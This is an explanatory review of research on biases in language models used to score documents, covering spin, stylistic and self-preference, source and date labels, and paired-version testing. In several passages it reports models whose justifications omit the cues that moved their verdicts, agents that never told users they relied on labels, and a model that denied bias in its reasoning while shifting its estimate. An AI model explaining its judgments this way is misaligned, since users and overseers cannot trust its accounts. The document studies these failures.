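Two reports can describe the same results and leave different impressions. Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the evidence supports, for instance by drawing attention away from a main result that was not statistically significant. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment with human experts. Each pair described one cancer trial in which the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the main outcomes. One version contained spin, which researchers had edited out of the other while keeping the length within 25 words of the original. The names of the treatments were hidden in both versions.

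The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they rated the version with spin 3.38 points higher. When cancer clinicians and researchers had answered the same question about the same abstracts, their ratings differed by only 0.71 points between versions. All 22 models shifted by more than that.

The paired versions don't contain the same facts, because leaving out inconvenient results is one way to spin a trial. In one example, both versions report that the main comparison, the time until the cancer progressed, was not statistically significant. The version with spin adds that, among patients who responded to treatment, the median response lasted 19.0 months with the new treatment and 10.8 months with the other. The neutral version omits those figures and reports deaths and treatment failures instead. A reader who rated the treatment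 higher after reading the version with spin would be responding partly to extra information. But the human experts read the same pairs, so the difference in facts can't explain why the models shifted nearly five times as far.

The models could often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the average over all models was 67%. Yet even the models that detected spin well rated the treatment higher when the abstract contained it. The difference in ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points when the prompt included an instruction to look for spin before rating the benefit, so the models apparently did not use their ability to detect spin without such an instruction.

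Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The spun versions generally scored higher on all five questions, including the one about the rigour of the study's method, which is close to the foundation's criterion. The difference on the benefit question was 1.99 points, smaller than in the first experiment, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o's weaker editing. They had no human ratings for this larger set. All the models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier.

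Models can also reproduce spin in their summaries. All 22 models wrote plain-language summaries of the abstracts, and three models then rated the benefit of the treatment from the summaries alone. Their ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher for summaries of the spun versions. If the foundation has one model summarise long reports and another score the summaries, the second model may receive the framing without the figures needed to detect it.

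### Conclusion

A model might also favour reports that reach a certain conclusion, for example that a programme is effective. This is harder to test than spin, because the conclusion depends on the evidence. Changing the last sentence of the reading report from "the programme improved reading" to "the programme did not improve reading" would make the report contradict its own results table and deserve a lower score. A fair test has to reverse the results as well, for example by swapping the figures for the pupils inside and outside the programme, which keeps the sample, the design and the precision of the estimate the same.

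People expect extra lessons to help, so a finding that they harmed reading is surprising. Giving a report with that finding a somewhat lower score is defensible if "strength of evidence" covers how likely the conclusion is to be true, but not if it covers only the design and data.

The spin experiments provide only indirect evidence on this. The spun abstracts had more favourable conclusions than the neutral ones, but they also differed in emphasis and in the results they reported, so the effect of the conclusion alone is unknown.

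Most of the evidence on political conclusions concerns the opinions that models express. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several such studies. In one, 24 models took eleven political orientation tests, and most gave left-of-centre answers. Another compared frontier models' responses to 2,500 political statements and found all the models left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. The paper argues that such tests were designed for people and don't resemble the work models do in practice. According to *MillStone* (2025), the results also depend on the wording of the prompt and on whether it forces a choice between fixed answers.

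A model that scores left of centre on a questionnaire won't necessarily mark down a good essay against rent control. A teacher can disagree with an essay and still give it a high mark, and a model may be able to do the same, but a questionnaire can't establish whether it does. The ratings that Germani and Spitale collected come closer to an assessment of a text, but they measured agreement, which a fair marker would set aside. A direct test would give a model equally good essays on both sides of many questions, with the same rubric, and compare the scores. The difficult part is establishing that the essays are equally good, since human markers have political views too.

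The person who writes the prompt may also influence which conclusion scores well. *MillStone* describes sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a view expressed in the prompt. If the foundation mentions in the prompt that it hopes to renew the programme's funding, a report with good news could therefore score higher. This is an inference from how models behave in conversation, but the foundation loses nothing by leaving the remark out.

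### Model-like prose

Li and colleagues' main result is that DeepSeek-R1 scored model-written papers higher than human-written ones, with averages of 6.21 and 5.94. Many papers were close to the pass mark, so this small difference meant that 78% of the model-written papers passed, compared with 49% of the human ones. When the researchers compared papers with the same keywords, the model-written paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human paper in 26%, and the rest were ties.

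DeepSeek-R1 was reviewing papers written by DeepSeek models, so the result might reflect a preference for its own model family. The researchers therefore repeated the reviews on three of the ten topics with models from other developers. GPT-4o gave the model-written papers 6.17 and the human-written ones 5.99, and a small Gemini model gave them 6.21 and 5.86.

Higher scores for model-written papers show bias only if those papers were no better than the human ones. To check this, the researchers took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had led by the most and had two people judge each pair without knowing who had written which paper. The judges preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the model-written one in 10 (33.3%), with 3 ties. Tossing a coin 27 times would give a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 about a quarter of the time, so the check is better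 evidence that people did not share the model's strong preference than that they preferred the human papers.

The result also can't be extended to all 100 pairs, because the researchers picked those in which the model's scores differed most, where they were most likely to be wrong. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper, and three had co-written the study. However, the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

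The model-written papers also differed in substance. A model that predicts its results can make them very tidy, and tidy results could raise a score regardless of the prose. To isolate the effect of the prose, the researchers had a model polish human papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase nearly as large as the average gap between the human and model-written papers.

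These papers scored below the human average before polishing. If the researchers picked them for their low scores, part of the rise could be regression to the mean. But scores also rose as the polished share increased, which regression to the mean would not explain. Polishing may also have made some arguments easier to follow, and a conference that values clear presentation would be right to reward that.

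It is less clear which features of the prose matter. The model-written papers were shorter, with shorter sentences, longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and across all 200 papers these features went with higher scores. But because the model-written papers scored higher as a group, these correlations would appear in the pooled data even if the reviewer were responding to something else about those papers.

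#### A null result from search

Balog and colleagues found no such preference when a model judged relevance. They took 4,000 pairs of a search query and a human-written passage, split evenly across four relevance levels assigned by human assessors. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the originals and the rewrites. If anything, the rewrites received slightly more of the lower ratings. The researchers also took the best possible ordering of search results, substituted the rewritten passages and had the model score it again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score went from 0.883 to 0.868 on one set of queries and from 0.818 to 0.825 on another, and neither change was statistically significant.

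The study covered only one pair of models from the same family, and the researchers call it preliminary, but it used many more texts than the polishing experiment did. The most likely reason for the different results is that the two studies used different criteria. Smoother phrasing hardly affects whether a passage answers a query, but style can easily affect an overall score for a research paper.

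The same study did find that model judges favoured search systems built on language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 0.947 to an ordering produced by another Gemini model and 0.864 to one built from human assessors' ratings. On the human ratings, the model's ordering scored 0.747 and the human-based one 0.892. The human-based ordering was bound to do well there because it was built from those ratings. The reversal therefore shows that the two models applied a similar standard of relevance, which differed from the human one. The prose was the same in both orderings, so the preference is for what another model selects, not how it writes.

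#### A model's own text

Models may rate their own writing higher than other models' writing. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models that handle both images and text write captions for 4,500 pictures and then score the captions, which produced almost 1.3 million scores. To separate preference from quality, they put every model's scores on a common scale to remove differences in leniency, then compared the scores that each model's captions received from the twelve assessors. Good captions should get high scores from all twelve, so quality is a poor explanation when only the model that wrote the captions rates them highly.

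All twelve models rated their own captions higher than the average assessor did. The method measures this difference relative to how much the assessors disagreed, so a large value can reflect a small difference in points when they nearly agreed. It also compares models only with each other, so it can't detect a preference for model-written text that all twelve share. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who used human ratings to hold quality fixed, found less uniform results, with one small model underrating its own text. The captions were also only one sentence long, so the findings may not apply to reports.

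#### Why the evidence on style is stronger

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a finding that language models used to score student essays tend to rate GPT-written text above human writing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested style more directly by altering the phrasing of student answers and having a Llama and a Qwen model grade them. Informal language and non-native phrasing lowered the scores for essays. They made little difference in mathematics, but the models gave nearly full marks to most answers there, and their scores had almost no correlation with human scores.

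Researchers have rewritten essays in a different style without changing the argument in several settings, including rewrites that make a text sound more confident. Evidence for a thematic bias in document scoring is thinner than for a stylistic one. It consists mainly of the negative-word correlation in 100 human papers and the differences between conference tracks, which point in opposite directions. The experiment with job titles is well controlled but did not involve scoring documents. The foundation therefore has good reason to suspect that its model would respond to the style of the reading report, but much weaker reason to assume that it would score the report higher or lower because of its subject.

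### Where the preferences come from

One proposed cause is that models favour text to which they assign a high probability. A language model writes by choosing likely tokens, so its own text is unusually predictable to that model. Koyama and colleagues suggest that when the same model assesses such a text, it again assigns it a high probability and scores it higher. In support, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites a study in which GPT-4 gave significantly higher scores to texts with lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If so, models with similar training would share the preference to some extent. Koyama and colleagues also found that some models from the same family favoured each other's captions, possibly because they share components and training data.

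A correlation between ratings and perplexity is not enough to show that models favor text because it is familiar, since predictable text may also be clearer and contain fewer mistakes. The retrieval study is evidence against a simple version of this idea. Passages rewritten by one Gemini model should have been fairly predictable to another, yet their ratings did not rise. Familiarity may affect ratings only when the criterion is vague.

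The content of the training text might explain a preference for a theme, which familiarity with phrasing can't easily do. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate AI with growth and innovation because so much writing about AI makes that connection. This would fit the salary results, in which the models exaggerated a real difference. The researchers did not test this explanation. Doing so would mean changing the training text and seeing whether the estimates change.

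Preference training is another possible cause. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people, or other models, have preferred. Trabelsi and colleagues note that this favours answers that seem helpful, ambitious or agreeable. A model trained this way might also rate upbeat documents more highly, which would fit both the spin results and the lower scores for negative abstracts. The evidence is only circumstantial. All eleven models in their study had already been trained to follow instructions, so the study couldn't separate the effect of that training from what the models had learned earlier. Testing the same model before and after preference training, on the same paired documents, would be more informative.

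Developers also make choices that could have a more direct effect, such as which examples to train on and what to tell the model about itself. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that instructions telling a model it is an AI assistant may strengthen its preference for AI. Their recommendation experiment gave no such instruction and AI still dominated the lists, so the instruction isn't necessary for the effect. However, the models could have learned in training that they are AI assistants.

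All eleven models, which came from nine developers in several countries, overestimated the salaries of AI jobs by more than those of matched jobs. The more plausible cause is something the developers have in common, such as similar training text, because a deliberate decision by one company can't explain a pattern across all nine. But the difference ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points, and the choices of individual developers may well explain part of that range. A foundation that switches to another company's model could therefore reduce a shared preference without getting rid of it.

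## Why one answer and its explanation do not reveal the bias

The experiments described so far found bias by comparing scores, for example with and without an author's name. The foundation has only one score for the reading report, a 6, and two sentences of justification. Even by reading these closely, its staff can't tell whether the institute's name, the style or the good news raised the score.

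### One score fits many explanations

Under the score equation, the foundation would see the same 6 if the report deserved a 6 and nothing else affected the score, if it deserved 5.2 and the institute's name added 0.8, or if it deserved 6.5 and noise took away 0.5.

The effect of the institute's name is the difference between this score and the one the same report would have received under another name. The foundation doesn't have that second score because nobody has asked the model for it. Even if the software kept the probability the model gave to every numeral, the foundation would still learn only how the model tends to score this report with this cover page.

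Even when a model is known to be biased, a single answer may not show whether the bias affected it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet: an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so about half of its estimates should have fallen on each side. About 90% of Claude Opus 4.8's estimates fell on the good side, as did 58% of GPT-5.6's. The researchers infer that the bet biased about 80% of Claude's estimates and 16% of GPT-5.6's. They can't tell which ones, because any estimate on the good side might have landed there without the bet.

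### Averaging removes noise but not bias

The staff could run the same prompt ten times and take the average. Suppose the report deserves a 6.0, the institute's name adds 0.4 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column of the table combines both errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Number of runs | Error of the average due to noise | Shift due to the cue | Typical total error |
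|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The scores now settle around 6.4. A single run that gave 6.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5.4 to 7.4, which includes the correct score. An average of 6.4 over ten runs would have an interval of about 6.1 to 6.7, which excludes it. The repeats have made the foundation more confident in a wrong number, and another ninety runs would hardly reduce the total error.

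A model can therefore be very consistent and still wrong. On the Brazilian essays, nine of Sunkavalli's twelve models reached a common standard of repeatability with one run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of American essays, even the best model's error was larger than the typical disagreement between two trained people. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes models whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable but depended heavily on the order of the two texts they compared. A model that always picked the first text would be perfectly consistent and have the largest possible order bias.

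Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured what repetition leaves behind when the right answers are known. Two models scored their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. The researchers then looked at every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, and counted an error if the incorrect one scored at least as high. If p is the probability of an error for a given pair, then

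p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. For a pair that comes out wrong in 30% of single runs, they are 0.09 and 0.21. Averaging over more runs generally pushes p towards 0 or 1, so a pair with a 30% error rate will nearly always come out right and one with a 70% error rate will nearly always come out wrong. The variance disappears, leaving only consistent errors. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate this trend to estimate that bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as the number of runs grows.

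That calculation uses "bias" more broadly than this report does, to include any mistake a model makes consistently, such as misreading the same line of code each time, whether or not an irrelevant cue causes it. The result shows that averaging soon stops helping, but not why the remaining errors occur.

Asking several models helps only to the extent that their biases differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Length is relevant to wordiness, but the models relied on it far more than people did, and a panel of such models would share that tendency.

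Averaging can reduce a bias if the cue changes between runs, as when the foundation compares two reports in both orders. Averaging ten runs of the same prompt would not reduce any bias the institute's name causes, because the name appears in every run.

### A shifted score can look reasonable

A score for the strength of evidence in a reading report cannot be checked the way a sum can. If a model adds 17 and 25 and gets 44, anyone can spot the mistake. But one careful reader might give the evidence a 5 and another a 7, so a score of 6.4 would surprise nobody, even if the evidence deserved a 6.0.

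In Sunkavalli's data, two trained raters typically differed by 0.63 points on one set of American essays scored from 1 to 6. A cue that added 0.4 points to an essay's score would change it by less than the usual gap between raters, so a teacher who checked the model's scores one at a time could find every one acceptable.

Across all 350 essays, however, the two raters' averages differed by only 0.7% of the scale, or about 0.04 points, because their disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. A bias that shifted every score by 0.4 points in the same direction would move the average by ten times that gap. So a bias can be too small to notice in any one document and still have a large effect on a group of them, especially if many are close to the pass mark.

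### Do justifications mention the cue?

A model's explanation of its score may leave out something that influenced it. The institute's name could have influenced the score for the reading report even if the justification doesn't mention it. A bias is called unverbalized when the model's stated reasoning does not cite its cause. One example is the loan approvals that rose when the applicant's religion was mentioned. Three studies planted cues in comparisons and then examined the explanations.

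#### Labels for source and date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt labelled each text with an invented date (1950 or 2025) or an invented source (human, language model or unknown). Some prompts for the Reddit answers also used the label "expert". The researchers then swapped the two labels without changing the texts.

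GPT-4o chose the first Reddit answer in 72% of pairs when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the first answer in 42%, a shift of 30 percentage points. Swapping the dates on the same answers shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points. On the stories, the shift was 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. With only 100 pairs, the smallest shifts, of 3 or 4 points, could easily be due to chance, but the largest could not.

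In their justifications, the models wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label. Some distrust of a factual answer from 1950 is defensible, since it might be out of date, but a model that based its verdict on the date should have said so in its explanation.

#### Six kinds of label

The follow-up study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models, all older ones by now, on the same kinds of text. It added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The average shift was about 18 points for the Reddit answers and 23 for the stories. On average, the label was mentioned in 10% of the explanations for the answers and 2% for the stories.

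These averages conceal large differences, as a selection of the results shows.

| Model | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Education | Stories | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Answers | 37 | 46% |
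| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Answers | 0 | 25% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories depended heavily on the date label, which it never mentioned. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 often mentioned the ethnicity label, but swapping it made almost no difference overall. So a model's explanation doesn't reliably show which cues affected its verdict. The results for dates also show that mentioning a cue didn't prevent the bias.

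Gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect on any of the six models. But the labels were explicit, and a model may treat a sentence that states an author's ethnicity differently from a name or a detail in a CV. Betley and colleagues cite a hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning gender or race in their reasoning.

#### Labels on equivalent summaries

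Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open-weight models. In most of their experiments, the models compared two summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. The prompt attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarising software. Other versions of the prompt swapped these labels, replaced them with an uninformative badge or left them out.

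After a model judged the summaries under swapped labels, the researchers revealed the true labels. With the plain prompt, the models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. These figures may overstate the influence of the labels, because a follow-up message correcting the prompt can also suggest that the model should change its answer. The researchers did not test a follow-up without new labels, which would have separated the two effects.

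In cases where the verdict had stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues measured whether an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the side the label favoured than to a description of the other side. They didn't count how often explanations mentioned the label. The wording was closer to the favoured side in about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's, but in no more than about 10% for the other three models. Explanations also changed heavily when the labels changed, even if the verdict didn't. The exact figures deserve caution because the reported distance between explanations is implausibly large for texts about the same summaries, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

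#### Newer models

Most of the models in these three studies are at least a year or two old, but Betley and colleagues found the same omission in newer ones. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.4, had to pick the best of four answers to each question in a data file. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four models of different ability. Both agents favoured answers labelled with the names of more capable models. In 1,000 runs, they never told the user that they had used the labels.

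Newer models don't seem much less sensitive to cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which uses twelve bias tests in the style of CALM, cues changed 8.7 of every 100 GPT-4o verdicts beyond what chance would explain. The median for five models from 2026 was 9.7.

### Why the explanation leaves the cue out

*The Silent Judge* asked the models to return the number of the better text first and a reason second. A model writes one token at a time, so the verdict was already written when the model began the reason, and the reason couldn't have influenced it. The model only had to continue with something that fitted the verdict, which makes the reason an after-the-fact justification.

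The prompt also told the models to consider correctness and clarity and to explain why the chosen response was better, so a remark about the author's age would have been an odd answer. This may partly explain why no explanation mentioned the label, and the models might have mentioned it more often if asked directly whether it mattered. But most assessment prompts are similar to the study's. The foundation, for example, also asks for reasons related to its criterion.

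Asking for the reasons before the score doesn't solve the problem, because the label is in the prompt while the model writes its reasons and can influence which strengths and weaknesses it picks. The score may then follow naturally from a one-sided list.

A model's explanation can also describe a cue as a merit. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text, or made it sound more confident, to see whether models would praise the padding as detail and the confidence as precision. With the plain prompt, padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that matched the cue. A foundation that reads "the report is detailed and precise" in a model's assessment can't tell whether the model is describing the report's evidence or its writing style.

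### The same fact can carry a different weight

A justification can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the model gives the reading report a 7 and writes, "The comparison supports the main claim, although a fifth of the schools left before the final test." With a different institute on the cover page, it might give a 5 and write, "A fifth of the schools left before the final test, which weakens the comparison." Both sentences are accurate, but they differ in how much the loss of schools counts against the report, which the foundation's prompt didn't specify.

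Betley and colleagues observed something similar when a user asked for research papers to help with a career decision. The user had an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but less interesting offer from another. Claude Fable 5 often cited a 2001 paper by Wrzesniewski and Dutton about how employees reshape their own jobs. In one summary, it stressed the limits on how far people can reshape a job that doesn't suit them, which is a reason to stay. In another, it stressed that a team leader is free to make a dull job more interesting, which is a reason to leave.

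The model cited the paper in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and in 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic and was considering leaving. Another model rated the summaries from 0 (a strong argument to stay) to 100 (a strong argument to leave). The average was 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when Anthropic was the current employer.

A user with only one of these answers could look up the paper and find the summary defensible, but the answer would not show that the model cites the paper less often when the companies are reversed. Similarly, the foundation could check every point in the justification against the reading report without learning which points the model would have made if the same report had come from another institute.

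### What a justification is good for

A justification is still useful for finding plain errors. If it gives the number of pupils in the programme as 80 and the report gives 800, the staff have found a mistake, whatever caused it. Asking for exact quotations and page numbers makes this easier, because the staff can check them against the report. They can also see whether the model applied the right criterion. For example, the report's readability is a poor basis for a score on strength of evidence.

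Accurate quotations show that the model's evidence exists, but not that it determined the score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that inspect a step-by-step record of another AI agent's work before judging it. Adding a claim about the result to the prompt still changed their verdicts, most of all when the claim was attributed to an expert in the field.

If a justification mentions an irrelevant cue, the staff have good reason to test that cue. DeepSeek Reasoner's remark about what a Chinese person would be expected to believe was a helpful clue. But the results for ethnicity labels show that a mention isn't proof of influence, and that a model may still be biased when its justification mentions no irrelevant cue.

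For the same reason, the foundation shouldn't choose a model because it mentions cues more often. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 solved school mathematics problems with biasing content added to the prompt. The two models changed correct answers about equally often because of this content, but their reasoning mentioned it at substantially different rates.

### Does longer reasoning make models more candid?

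Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Depending on the service, the user may see all of this reasoning, a summary or none of it. The reasoning can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards, so it is a more promising place to look for a cue.

*Lie to Me* (2026) counted keywords that referred to a hint planted in the prompt. On average, twelve reasoning models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A reader who sees only the final answer therefore misses most of the mentions. The keyword count doesn't measure how often models admitted being influenced, because it includes cases in which the model notes the hint only to dismiss it.

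*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 0.5% only in its answer. This gap was about as common after short reasoning as after long reasoning.

A model can also repeatedly deny being biased during long reasoning. In one run of the giraffe experiment, an estimate below 40 million would send the donation to the good cause. According to the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 called the bet an attempt at manipulation and promised to ignore it. Yet its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million as it lowered the assumed number of spots per giraffe from 450 to 300. It called both 48 million and 41 million honest answers. Each assumption sounds reasonable, and the bias appears only in the direction of the changes and where they stopped.

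How openly a model discussed the bet depended largely on the model. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause, whereas a large share of the bias in Claude models came from runs in which the model denied it in its reasoning. For most models, longer reasoning went with less bias, but Betley and colleagues warn against concluding that it was the cause. A model may stop early when its first estimate falls on the good side and keep revising when it falls on the bad side. Longer runs would then include more estimates that started and stayed on the bad side.

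Asking a model to explain itself before it chooses can strengthen a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this on four small models by estimating how much an option's position affected their choices. The effect grew in all four when they explained themselves first, and in one it also changed direction.

If the foundation wants to read the model's reasoning, it should check whether it is getting the original text or a summary. When Betley and colleagues compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8, the summaries looked more candid than the original reasoning. They sometimes left out the model's claims of honesty, and sometimes described the bet as an influence when the original contained no such acknowledgement.

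## Testing with two versions of the same document

To find out how the model would score the reading report under another institute's name, the foundation can change the name on the cover page and ask the model to assess the report again. If the two versions differ only in the name, they deserve the same score, so any consistent difference between their scores comes from the name.

Testing with two versions of a document is difficult because noise can change a score even when no cue has changed, and because it is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in a test on 504 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. They took 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas, had one model rewrite them in contrasting styles, and had six other models review every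 version.

### Preparing the versions

The tester first names the cue, narrowly enough that two people with the same instructions would make much the same change. "Writing style" is too broad. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose two narrower cues. One was expressed confidence, which depends on hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and on boosters such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". The other was whether the English resembled a native or a non-native speaker's. The non-native versions had a narrower range of vocabulary, stock academic phrases and sentence structures, but no deliberate mistakes.

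The next step is to write rules for what has to stay the same. The rewriting model, Claude Opus 5, had to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, add nothing, and preserve the length and paragraph structure. For the reading report, the rules would cover the sample, the results table, the loss of schools and the stated limitations. The staff should write them before seeing any scores, because otherwise they may find fault only with the pairs whose results they dislike.

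A tester can change the name on a cover page with one edit by hand, but changing a document's style usually means having a model rewrite the text. The quality of the rewrite can depend on whether it adds or removes a feature. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites that added a feature at 9.4 out of 10 on average, and those that removed one at 8.0.

Rewriting also changes things that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever else it had to change. If the tester compares the original with a rewrite, the comparison mixes the effect of these corrections with that of the cue. They therefore rewrite twice. To measure the effect of a positive tone, they have a model turn a positive text negative and then turn the result positive again. The tester compares the two rewrites, which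 are both free of typing errors.

Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring how much beginning with a vowel affected a film review's score from a reward model, which rates texts for use in training other models. The true effect should be about zero. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with single rewrites then gave a negative effect that grew with the number of errors, whereas comparing two rewrites gave an effect near zero however many errors there were. The method relies on the unwanted changes being similar in both directions and affecting the score in the same way whether or not the cue is present. It would not help, for example, if adding hedges made sentences clumsy but removing them did not.

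Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared rewrites with each other. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average of 5.29 out of 10, the confident versions 4.74 and the hedged versions 4.52. Comparing the originals with the hedged versions would have suggested that hedging lowers the score by 0.77 points, but the two rewrites differ by only 0.22. Something the rewrites have in common probably explains most of the fall. One possible cause is a rule to delete every reference to an appendix, which may have made it look as if proofs and extra experiments were missing.

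Before scoring anything, the tester checks that the two versions differ in the cue but not in the content. The table gives some of these checks for the confidence rewrites. The consistency score comes from AlignScore, a model that estimates how well one text supports the statements in another.

| Version | Boosters per 1,000 words | Hedges per 1,000 words | Factual consistency with the original (0 to 1) | Sentences identical to the original |
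|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Confident | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.965 | 80.2% |
| Hedged | 0.7 | 13.6 | 0.895 | 71.9% |

The confident versions had about half as many hedges as the originals, while the hedged versions had nine times as many, so the experiment compares fairly ordinary prose with heavily hedged prose. It can show that a model responds to hedging, but the effect is likely to be smaller among real papers, which differ less in how much they hedge.

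In the language rewrites, the native versions used a more varied vocabulary, as intended, but also more hedges (2.3 per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the non-native versions). If a model scores hedged writing lower, the extra hedging could hide a slight preference for native English.

### Scoring each version

Each version goes to the assessing model in its own new conversation, with the same instructions, because putting both in one prompt would turn the test into a comparison. The runs should also happen at about the same time, in mixed order, so that an unannounced update to the model can't affect one version more than the other. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) took a related precaution when it had 500 citations judged again with byte-identical prompts, so that a changed verdict could not come from the citation or from how the prompt presented it.

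The tester also needs to know how much scores vary when nothing changes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten of the papers ten times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 0.5 points for four of the models, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference between two single Gemini reviews of the same text would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1.75 points (1.24 × √2), so one pair of scores from that model provides almost no evidence about a cue's effect.

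Repeating each assessment and averaging the scores makes them more reliable. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), differences between papers accounted for only about 42% of the variance in single ratings. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, five runs would raise that share to about 78%. But if the total number of runs is fixed, the foundation usually learns more by adding new pairs than by repeating old ones, because the effect of a cue also varies between documents. Repeats make more sense when preparing and checking a pair takes a lot of staff time.

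Harmless edits provide another baseline. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made 540 versions of research papers with changes such as British instead of American spelling, passive instead of active sentences, or a different layout. On a sample of 48 papers, they compared the points each review made before and after such an edit. Depending on the reviewing system, 27% to 57% of the points appeared in both reviews. Without a baseline, a tester who saw this much change after altering a cue could easily mistake it for bias.

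### Comparing scores and decisions

All six models in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one. The last two columns count decision flips, in which the two versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark of 4.5 out of 10.

| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Ratio | Passed only when confident | Passed only when hedged |
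|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |

The ratio leaves out ties, so it measures how consistent the direction of the shift is, not its size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both versions the same score in 54% of cases, and its average scores differed by 0.4 points. Across all models, 85% of pairs differed by at most one point.

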